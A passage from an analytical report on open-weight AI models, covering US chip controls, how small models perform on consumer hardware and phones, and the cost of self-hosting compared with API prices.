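The leader can also try to stop the copying. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

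Labs can also keep their best models off the market, but this hasn't worked as well as one might expect. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the US developer's finding that Z.ai's exploit-building model was on a par with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns targeted its generally available models, not Mythos. Z.ai may have learned a good deal from weaker Claude and GPT models, but it probably didn't catch up with Mythos by copying it.

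### Chip controls and the pace of releases

Chinese labs that could not buy advanced chips because of US export controls could still rent them in data centres abroad, and that route is now narrower. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

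The Business Times reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how Washington judges the rule. Slower releases would increase the average lag behind closed models. If each new open-weight model matches a closed model three months old, a release every six months lets the lag grow from three months to nine before the next release, for an average of six. With a release every twelve months, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Other Chinese labs' releases would fill some of the gap, though the rule applies to them too.

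Less computing would probably also make each new model weaker when it arrives. Anthropic argues that distillation also takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit both ways of improving. In the simple model above, if a lab kept its fivefold saving from distillation but its computing fell from a tenth of the leader's to a twentieth, its lag would grow from six months to a year. If it kept its chips but lost the saving, its lag would grow to 20 months.

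Epoch thought in April that the gap between US and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because US companies were building data centres on an enormous scale and China could not quickly make enough chips of its own. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap may already be widening. Epoch also raised the possibility that labs with more chips would use AI to speed up their own research, but judged the effect noticeable at most. The effect has grown quickly since then. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A lab with a tenth of the computing power can run far fewer AI researchers, even if its model is nearly as good.

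Smuggled chips, better Chinese chips and any rented capacity that still gets a licence would have the opposite effect. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro before the November rule took effect, so the rule will probably not have its full impact until Chinese labs release their 2027 models.

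## What small models can do on local hardware

The open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier run in data centres, as closed models do. People who want to run AI on their own machines instead of renting it will have to use small models. The best of these give acceptable answers to most everyday questions, and a small model trained for one narrow task can beat a frontier model at that task. Small models are much less reliable at hard reasoning and long jobs, and phones can comfortably run only very small ones.

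### Making a model fit

A device needs enough memory to hold the whole model, and it has to read the active weights from that memory again for every token it writes. The reading is usually the bottleneck, so a rough ceiling on speed is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second, limits how fast a model can generate text. Apple's M4 Max, a chip for expensive laptops and desktops, reads 546 GB per second, so a dense 20 GB model can generate at most about 27 tokens per second on it, unless the software predicts several tokens ahead. An iPhone 16 Pro reads 60 GB per second and has only 8 GB of memory.

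A mixture of experts is one of the main ways developers work within these limits. It raises the maximum speed but saves no memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but the device reads only about 1.5 GB of that for each token.

Using fewer bits per weight makes a model faster and reduces the memory it needs, but lowers its accuracy. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Intelligence per Watt* that scores on reasoning tests fell by about 2.5 percentage points when going from 16 bits to 8, and again from 8 to 4. At 4 bits, Qwen3-14B scored 49.0% on graduate-level questions, down from 54.5% at 16 bits, but used less than a third of the energy. The 4-bit version needs 7 GB and did about as well as Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which needs 8 GB and scored 48.5%.

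4-bit files are often larger than the simple rule predicts. The rule predicts 13.5 GB for Qwen3.8-27B. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a version one user made for a small NVIDIA desktop machine, takes up 20.8 GB because it keeps parts of the model at higher precision to preserve quality.

Distillation on a larger model's answers and fine-tuning on examples of the job improve a model that is already small.

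### The best model on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that run on a single gaming card trailed frontier models. It picked the strongest open-weight models that would fit, when quantized to 4 bits, on the top gaming card of the time, first the RTX 4090 and then the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It fitted one trend line to their scores and another to those of frontier models, and measured the average time between the two lines.

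| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | A mix of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. GPT-5 came out three weeks after EXAONE and scored 85%.

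The lag was longest on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions. This fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, which covered open-weight models of any size, also found a longer lag on private tests. But the small models' Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year and the frontier's by 80, so the Arena lag was shrinking.

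Epoch calculated that an RTX 5090 could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if the model handles only 8,000 tokens at a time. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for a single answer. Epoch estimates that this increases the working memory from about 7 GB to 16 GB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

Newer designs have eased this problem. In Qwen3.8-27B, only one layer in four keeps a record that grows with the text. Based on the dimensions in its model card, the record should take about 0.3 GB for 8,000 tokens and 8.6 GB for 262,000, if the software stores it at 8 bits. The 20.8 GB version of the model and the record for a 262,000-token text would just about fit on a 32 GB card.

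As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open models included no 2026 update of its estimate for consumer hardware. Its four-month lag from May covers open-weight models of any size. The most recent evidence comes from a developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, which in August 2026 compared Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February.

| Test | Who made it | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
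|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (QwenSWEBench) | Alibaba | 49.3 | 79.0 | 63.8 |
| Long office tasks (CoWorkBench) | Alibaba | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Others | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| Writing a whole code repository (NL2Repo-Bench) | Others | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Operating a computer through its screen (OSWorld-Verified) | Others | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
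| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Others | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Others | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B beat Opus 4.6 on both of Alibaba's own tests but trailed it on four of the other five. The widest gap was on Humanity's Last Exam, which requires a lot of specialist knowledge that a small model has less room to store. A single public test can prove little about a model. The older Qwen3.6-27B tied with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a public coding benchmark, but trailed it by 14.5 points on Alibaba's own software test.

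Taken at face value, these scores put a model that fits on one gaming card about six months behind the frontier, at the short end of Epoch's range. Osman was more cautious in a 2026 talk, forecasting that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind the closed frontier, so his forecast implies a lag of about two years.

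### A million single questions

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested small models on about a million questions to estimate how much ordinary use the models could take over, which hard benchmarks don't show. Half were real prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, and the other half were reasoning questions in subjects such as maths, physics and chemistry. The researchers also added 38,500 questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

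The study tested more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters, from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. The hardware ranged from a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip to NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The study compared these models with the best closed models of October 2025, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Reasoning and exam questions had reference answers. For the chat prompts, an AI judge compared each small model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and the researchers counted a win or a tie as correct.

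For 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the 20-odd local models gave a correct answer, but in practice nobody knows in advance which model that will be. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3% correctly, and it needs a computer with far more memory than a gaming card has. Qwen3-14B answered 60.0% correctly and Qwen3-4B 49.6%.

Counting a question as answered if any model gets it right inflates the score, especially on multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question. If 20 models guessed at random, the chance that at least one of them was right would be

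1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Real models answer many questions correctly and tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is much smaller than that. But on some tests the pool of small models scored higher than the pool of closed ones, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to the small pool having more than 20 models and the closed pool three.

The 88.7% is also roughly an unweighted average over the four question sets, so 12,000 exam questions count as much as 500,000 chats. An appendix gives 98.4% for the chat prompts and 63.0% for the reasoning questions, two figures that average 80.7%. A chart in the same paper shows 88.3% for the reasoning questions. The 71.3% for the best single model is a better guide to what one person with one good machine could expect.

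The chat results need particular caution. By the same measure, GPT-5 won or tied on 81.9% of the chat prompts and gpt-oss-120B on 89.2%. OpenAI's best model of the time was surely not worse at chat than its free one, so probably either the judge was poor at telling good answers apart or the prompts were too easy to show the difference between models. The paper also names the judge as GPT-4o in one appendix and as Qwen3-235B in another. If it was Qwen3-235B, the model was judging other models' answers against its own.

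The growth over time is more convincing, because the researchers used the same questions throughout:

| Year | Best local model | Machine | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Workstation card with 24 GB | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Workstation card with 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | Mac Studio with 128 GB | 71.3% |

The paper's title refers to accuracy divided by the power the chip draws, which rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. About 3.1-fold of that came from better models, which raised accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%. The other 1.7-fold came from hardware, as the chip's average draw fell from about 290 watts to about 170. But the 2025 machine also had five times the memory of the 2023 one, and gpt-oss-120B would not have fitted without the extra memory, so someone who kept the 2023 card would have gained less.

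The gain was 18-fold when measured per joule, which accounts for how long an answer takes as well as the power used, because newer machines also finish sooner. On the same models, a data-centre chip still achieved 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt.

The main study covered only single messages with single answers, so it leaves out long conversations, work with tools and tasks that take many steps. The researchers also removed prompts longer than 32,000 characters, which excludes most questions about a long report or a large body of code. If the argument's critics are right about how much more long jobs cost than short ones, API providers earn much of their money from such work.

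### Work with many steps

In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a few models on 245 multi-step tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require a general assistant to use tools, and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line jobs. Each model ran on a Mac with 128 GB of memory and on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

| Model | Test | On the Mac | On the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GAIA | 14.2% | 16.4% |
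| Qwen3-30B | GAIA | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Terminal-Bench 2 | 28.2% | 30.4% |

Moving from the server to the Mac lowered scores by only about two percentage points, although the Mac took about 11 times as long. The researchers take this to suggest that their findings on single questions carry over. That is fair for the hardware, but the models failed most of the tasks on either machine. The appendix has no scores for closed models, so it doesn't show how many of these failures a frontier model would have avoided.

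Small models have improved at this kind of work since then. Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, far above the scores in the table, though the version of the test and the software around the model were different. On DeepSWE, a test of long coding tasks, it scored 42.2%, up from its predecessor's 13.3%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of very hard agent tasks, it passed 20.4% on the first attempt.

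Some of the failures come from the harness, the software around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and handles errors. To use a tool, the model has to write a command in an exact format, and one missing bracket can make the call fail. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which compared five harnesses on models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, describes these errors as the main failure in small-model runs. Developers can prevent them with constrained decoding, in which the software stops the model from choosing any token that would break the format, but this can make the content of the answers worse.

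Most harnesses also assume a large cloud model that can keep track of very long texts, which small models do poorly. Better harnesses should therefore recover some of the lost performance. *Mingbird* (2026) presents one designed for small models on an ordinary Windows computer without a separate graphics card. Better harnesses help less when the model chooses the wrong step, and such mistakes add up over a long task.

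*Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that small models don't need to match frontier models at everything, because most of a personal assistant's work is calling apps, scheduling and summarising. Its best example is WideSeek-R1-4B, a search agent with 4 billion parameters, which did about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on tests of finding information using tools. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and trained it mainly for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison is between a specialised search model and an older, more general one. The paper acknowledges that small models remain far behind in open-ended science, coding from vague instructions and tasks that require deep knowledge of the world.

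### How far a model can shrink

DeepSeek's own distilled models are the clearest test of how much ability survives in a smaller model. Epoch AI set the results for the Qwen versions side by side:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
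| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Going from 32 billion parameters to 1.5 billion lowered scores by 44 points on AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students, and by 10 points on MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems. A buyer who looked only at MATH would miss most of the loss. On GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing scores 25%, the smallest model kept very little of the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over guessing.

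The 32-billion-parameter model has nearly as many active parameters as R1 but only about a twentieth of the total, so it needs far less memory. Distillation clearly helped it, since the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA. The smaller models may be weaker than the table suggests. In Epoch AI's data on gaming cards, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model has an independent GPQA score of 48%, 11 points below DeepSeek's figure. Epoch's newsletter says it would be surprising if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

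Running a small model several times on the same problem can make up for some of the loss. According to *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that makes eight attempts at once matches or beats a 32-billion-parameter model that makes one, while using less memory, time and energy. A single user's graphics card has spare capacity for the extra attempts, whereas in a data centre they would compete with other customers' requests.

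If each attempt has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight succeeds 90% of the time. The user still has to find the successful one. In coding, a program can often do this by running tests on all eight attempts. For a legal question or a summary, someone would have to read all eight answers and choose.

### One narrow task

Shrinking a model matters much less when it has only one job. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested this on relation extraction, which means labelling how the people or things in a passage are connected, such as a person and their place of birth. They fine-tuned five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on labelled examples, using methods that fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the real connections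 and invents fewer false ones.

The best model with under a billion parameters was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, which takes up about 0.25 GB at 4 bits. It averaged 0.83 on general texts, while GPT-5.4 managed 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less, at 0.66. Among the small models, larger ones did only slightly better than smaller ones of the same family.

The comparison favours the small model, because the frontier models got only a short instruction and no examples. Success on such a test depends largely on applying labels exactly as the dataset's creators did, and the small model had been fine-tuned on their labels. Christou and Tsoumakas say the result does not mean small models are intrinsically stronger. RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model that reads text but can't hold a conversation, also beat both frontier models after training on the task.

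The fine-tuned models scored 0.833 on fiction and biography, compared with 0.578 for GPT-5.4. Their lead was widest on a set of novels that GPT-4o had labelled, so the small models had partly learned to imitate GPT-4o. Their lead was smaller on biographies that people had labelled, 0.92 to 0.83.

A small specialist can beat a frontier model on at least one kind of task if a company has labelled examples and the task stays the same. Many companies can meet both conditions. An insurer that sorts millions of similar claims does, but neither condition holds for an employee who asks a different question every hour. RoBERTa's result also shows that companies could have trained such specialists in 2019, before the Chinese open-weight models existed.

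### Phones and laptops

Phones are the hardest local hardware to run models on. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, ran eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, one of the most powerful Android phones. Each model summarised a short text in up to 100 tokens, 30 times. All eight ran, but only those of up to about 3 billion parameters were fast enough for conversation. The models of 8 and 9 billion took more than ten seconds. Cheaper phones couldn't run the models reliably.

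*Beyond Scaling* reports 30 to 80 tokens per second on current consumer chips, including the chip family used in the S25 Ultra. Both results can be right because speed depends heavily on model size, and Ehsani and colleagues used only the phone's main processor, not its graphics or AI hardware.

A summary used about 50 joules with the smallest model and more than 300 with the largest. A large phone's battery holds about 70,000 joules, enough for more than 200 summaries with the largest model. At 3 joules per token, a 20,000-token reasoning answer would use 60,000 joules, nearly the whole battery, and take more than half an hour. It would take even longer as the phone heated up, because phones have no fan and slow down when hot. The researchers let the phone cool for 200 seconds between runs, which people using an assistant would not do.

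OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, uses about 1 billion at a time. On a phone, it matched dense models of 1 to 2 billion parameters in speed and energy use. But the phone still had to hold all 7 billion in memory, which the model shares with every other app. A more elaborate 4-bit format saved memory but did not reduce energy use.

Newer small models can also be slower than older ones of the same size. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested three generations of Qwen's half-billion-parameter model on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. The third generation solved 42% of school maths problems, up from 17% for the first, but ran at 17.3 tokens per second, down from 22.8.

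*Intelligence per Watt* tested Qwen3-4B at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro and a desktop Mac with an M4 Max. The phone took 37 seconds per question and answered 38.0% correctly, while the Mac took 3.5 seconds and answered 44.5% correctly. The phone drew so little power that its accuracy per watt was seven times the Mac's, but that metric doesn't measure whether users would accept the longer wait.

Laptops and desktops trade speed against memory. Gaming cards are fast but hold 32 GB at most, while Apple's machines can hold much more but read it more slowly. Software is another limit. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) found that the RTX 5090 took more than twice as long as the older RTX 4090 to produce its first token, possibly because the software had not caught up with the newer chip. It also found that the fastest software takes time to support new open models.

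Battery life limits laptops too. The figures for gpt-oss-120B imply that the Mac Studio's chip drew about 170 watts. At that rate, a 100 watt-hour battery, about the largest airlines normally allow on board, would last 35 minutes. A laptop that runs a model of this size for long will be slower than the desktop or need to stay plugged in.

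## What it costs to run a model yourself

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can often pay less than OpenAI or Anthropic would charge for their best models. It seldom pays less than a hosting provider would charge to run the same open-weight model, because the provider spreads its hardware costs over many customers.

### Prices per million tokens

The closed models' prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Google's prices are those in effect from 1 December 2026, when a half-price promotion on Gemini 4 Carbon ended. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and stored, so the provider can charge less to read it again. The blended price is based on nine input tokens for every output token, the mix Tunguz used in July.

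| Model | Sold by | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $11.20 | Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $11.20 | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $5.60 | Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $5.60 | Dec 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3 | $0.15 | $15 | $4.20 | Nov 2026 |
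| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $2.80 | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.14 | Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.14 | Nov 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $3 | $0.30 | $15 | $4.20 | Jul 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $1.40 | – | $4.40 | $1.70 | Jul 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.20 | Sep 2026 |
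| Kimi K3 | Doubleword (host) | $3 | $0.30 | $15 | $4.20 | 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Doubleword (host) | $0.66 | $0.13 | $3.41 | $0.94 | 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | Doubleword (host) | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.18 | $0.10 | 2026 |

SemiAnalysis took K3's price from Moonshot's technical blog, and Taboga lists the price of GLM-5.2. The V4.1 Flash price comes from *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026). *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* is a catalogue page from Doubleword, which runs open-weight models for customers.

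Moonshot AI's K3, the best-known Chinese model, is not cheap. It costs as much as Gemini 4 Neon and 50% more than GPT-6.2 Sol, although an earlier version of Sol already outscored it in July. Doubleword charges exactly what Moonshot does for K3, as most hosts on OpenRouter did when the model launched.

The cheapest closed models, GPT-6 Luna (on OpenAI's price list) and Claude Haiku 5.5, also cost less than DeepSeek's own V4.1 Flash service, even at its off-peak rate, though Haiku costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. Only Doubleword's hosted V4 Flash is cheaper than these two. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the same version of V4 Flash in September at $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output off-peak, so Doubleword was charging less than half as much for input and about a quarter as much for output. This is evidence against Liang's claim that outside hosts cannot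 match DeepSeek's costs, unless Doubleword was selling at a loss.

Popular comparisons usually pair the most expensive models with the cheapest. In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) compared Fable 5, at $50 per million output tokens, with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 87 cents. It attributed the gap to cheaper electricity in China, thinner margins and low-cost local chips. But by Tunguz's estimate, the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2 that month.

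### What a finished task costs

Models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work, so a lower price per token may not mean a lower bill. Artificial Analysis ran its whole set of benchmarks on each model in July 2026, and Taboga compiled the bills:

| Model | Output price per million | Cost of the whole suite | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
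| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6 | $640 | 52 |

K3's input and output prices were both 30% of Fable 5's, but its bill was 43% of Fable's. If the two models used input and output in similar proportions, K3 used about 44% more tokens. Its 130 million output tokens cost $1,950, or 80% of its bill. GPT-5.6 Sol, K3's closest rival among closed models, had twice K3's output price but cost only 41% more to run.

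K3 scored six points higher than GLM-5.2 on the index but cost 3.4 times as much, and Fable 5 scored three points higher than K3 but cost 2.3 times as much. Whether the extra points are worth the money depends on the work. Grok 4.5, a closed American model, cost the least of all.

At these speeds, K3 would take about five minutes to write 10,000 tokens, Fable 5 a little over two minutes and GLM-5.2 less than one. K3's speed depends on the provider's hardware and how heavily the provider loads it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 62 tokens per second, nearly twice Taboga's number.

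The cost per task can differ only slightly among small, cheap models. On the same index, DeepSeek's July version of V4 Flash scored 50 and cost 3 cents per task, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 and cost 5 cents, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a smaller model can partly make up for its size by reasoning at greater length. The buyer then pays for more tokens at a lower price each. Developers can also train a large model to use fewer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the company did this with the model, and that fewer retries lower the cost per task. The number of tokens in a text also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic says the tokenizer it introduced with Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than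 the previous one, which would raise the cost of processing that text by up to 35% at the same listed price per token.

Cached input makes the biggest difference for agents, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of input, including the model's previous answer, and 500 tokens of output. In total, the model rereads about 9.9 million cached tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 50,000.

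| Part of the job | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading stored text | $1.98 | $2.97 | $0.03 |
| New input | $2.00 | $0.60 | $0.03 |
| Output | $2.00 | $0.75 | $0.03 |
| Total | $5.98 | $4.32 | $0.09 |

The Fable figure for new input includes Anthropic's 25% surcharge for storing text. Fable's list prices are 2.7 times K3's, but this job costs only 1.4 times as much on Fable because Anthropic charges less than Moonshot for stored text. If K3 needed 125 steps instead of 100, the job would cost $6.34, more than on Fable. DeepSeek's small model would cost less than a sixtieth as much as either, if it could do the job.

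Many companies use more than one model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told the *Wall Street Journal* that building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 on GPT-5.5 and $1,339 with the work split between its own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Cursor sells Composer, so it has a reason to publicise the result, but the saving did not require anyone to run a model on their own servers.

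### When a server pays for itself

A self-hoster pays a fixed sum each month for servers, whether or not anybody uses them, and a small running cost for each token. An API customer pays only for tokens. The two bills are equal at

break-even tokens per month = monthly fixed cost ÷ (API price per token − own running cost per token)

Suppose a company rents a server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips for $15,000 a month, or about $2.60 per chip per hour. The rent covers electricity, so the running cost per token is close to zero. The company breaks even at 1 billion output tokens a month if the alternative is an API that charges $15 per million. If the alternative is a hosted open model at 50 cents per million, it needs 30 billion a month, or about 11,600 tokens per second nonstop.

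| Output price per million | Who charges it | Break-even tokens per month | Tokens per second, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | 375 million | 145 |
| $15 | Gemini 4 Neon, Kimi K3 | 1 billion | 390 |
| $3.41 | Hosted Kimi K2.6 | 4.4 billion | 1,700 |
| $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 30 billion | 11,600 |
| $0.18 | Hosted DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83 billion | 32,000 |

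Whether a server can produce 11,600 tokens a second depends on the model and on how well the operator runs it. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that each of its eight-chip servers generated an average of about 14,800 tokens a second when running V3 and R1, which have 37 billion active parameters. But DeepSeek is a specialist lab and was using more than 200 servers, some of which only processed prompts. Reaching 390 tokens a second is much easier, but a company with one server would need nearly 80% of DeepSeek's performance around the clock to match the price of a 50-cent API.

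These break-even figures include only output tokens. API customers also pay for input, which lowers the break-even. With nine uncached input tokens for each output token, a K3 customer pays $42 per million output tokens in all, and the break-even falls from 1 billion output tokens to about 360 million. The company's own server also has to process that input, which takes chip time. Heavy caching moves the break-even most of the way back up.

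The comparison with Fable or Astra is also the least fair. A company cannot download those models, so it has to replace them with an open-weight model that may do the job less well. If the open-weight model is good enough, the company could also buy access to it from a host, so the cost of running it should be compared with the host's price. By that comparison, a company that rents a server to run DeepSeek V4 Flash is almost certain to lose money.

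The case for self-hosting is strongest for Kimi K3, because hosts charge so much for it. Its 1.56 TB of weights would need three of the H100 servers, which have 640 GB of memory each. The three servers would cost $45,000 a month, so the company would break even at 3 billion output tokens a month, or about 1,200 a second. That is under 50 a second per chip, well below the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported with a smaller model. A self-hoster also avoids paying whatever share of the host's price goes to Moonshot. A company that already pays a host $100,000 a month for K3 could reasonably compare the cost of running it, but few organisations use that much of one model.

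The break-even point also changes when API prices do. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's price from 28 cents per million output tokens to 66 cents off-peak, and V4-Pro's from 87 cents to $1.98 off-peak. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to models, pointed out that the new V4-Flash rate was 2.4 times the old one. A month later, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro customers to V4.1 Flash and billing them at Flash rates, 60 cents off-peak. If a company had rented the $15,000 server in August to avoid the V4-Pro price, its break-even would have risen from 7.6 billion tokens a month to 25 billion. It could also have switched to V4.1 Flash, since DeepSeek published the weights, but it would have had to do the engineering itself.

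### Why large providers pay less per token

A chip serving one request reads all the active weights from memory to produce each token. If it serves 100 requests together, it reads the weights once and produces one token for each request. This batching lowers the cost per token until the chip reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed or of its memory for the conversations in progress.

Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so a batch must contain 56 tokens for each expert to process one on average. Efficient batches are many times larger. A company with 20 engineers using K3 would seldom have 56 requests running at once, while a large host would have thousands.

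Providers also charge more for fast responses, which require smaller batches. Anthropic charges double for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate and will cost six times from March 2027. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, and OpenAI gives 40% off background requests that may take up to eight hours. A provider can fill gaps between urgent requests with ones that can wait, but a self-hoster has far fewer requests of either kind.

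Idle hardware is the other large difference. DeepSeek charges half price outside its peak hours, which are nine to noon and two to six in the afternoon, Beijing time, Monday to Friday. Peak hours make up 35 of the 168 hours in a week. DeepSeek (2026) said the two rates were meant to balance demand. The office day in New York and California falls entirely in the half-price hours, so DeepSeek can sell American customers the capacity that Chinese customers leave idle at night.

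A company's own server has no such customers. If its staff use it 50 hours a week, it has to produce a week's worth of tokens in 30% of the time. Matching the 50-cent API would then take about 39,000 tokens a second during working hours, far more than DeepSeek reported for one server. Matching the $15 price would take about 1,300, which is still feasible. A self-hoster can narrow the gap by running overnight jobs, such as sorting documents, if it has enough of them.

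Staff costs work the same way. If looking after the server takes one engineer who costs $15,000 a month with benefits, every break-even figure for the single server doubles. Adding a spare server as well would triple the original figures. A host with a thousand servers needs more engineers than a company with one, but far fewer than a thousand times as many.

Newer models may widen the provider's advantage. Doubleword lists V4 Flash at 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active per token. According to Doets, V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion for each token it reads. The newer model therefore does over a third less arithmetic per input token but needs nearly twice the memory to hold it. DeepSeek says the new design lets it serve more users at lower cost. That suits an operator whose memory is always in use, but a small self-hoster has to buy the extra memory before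 it gains anything.

### A model on a machine someone already owns

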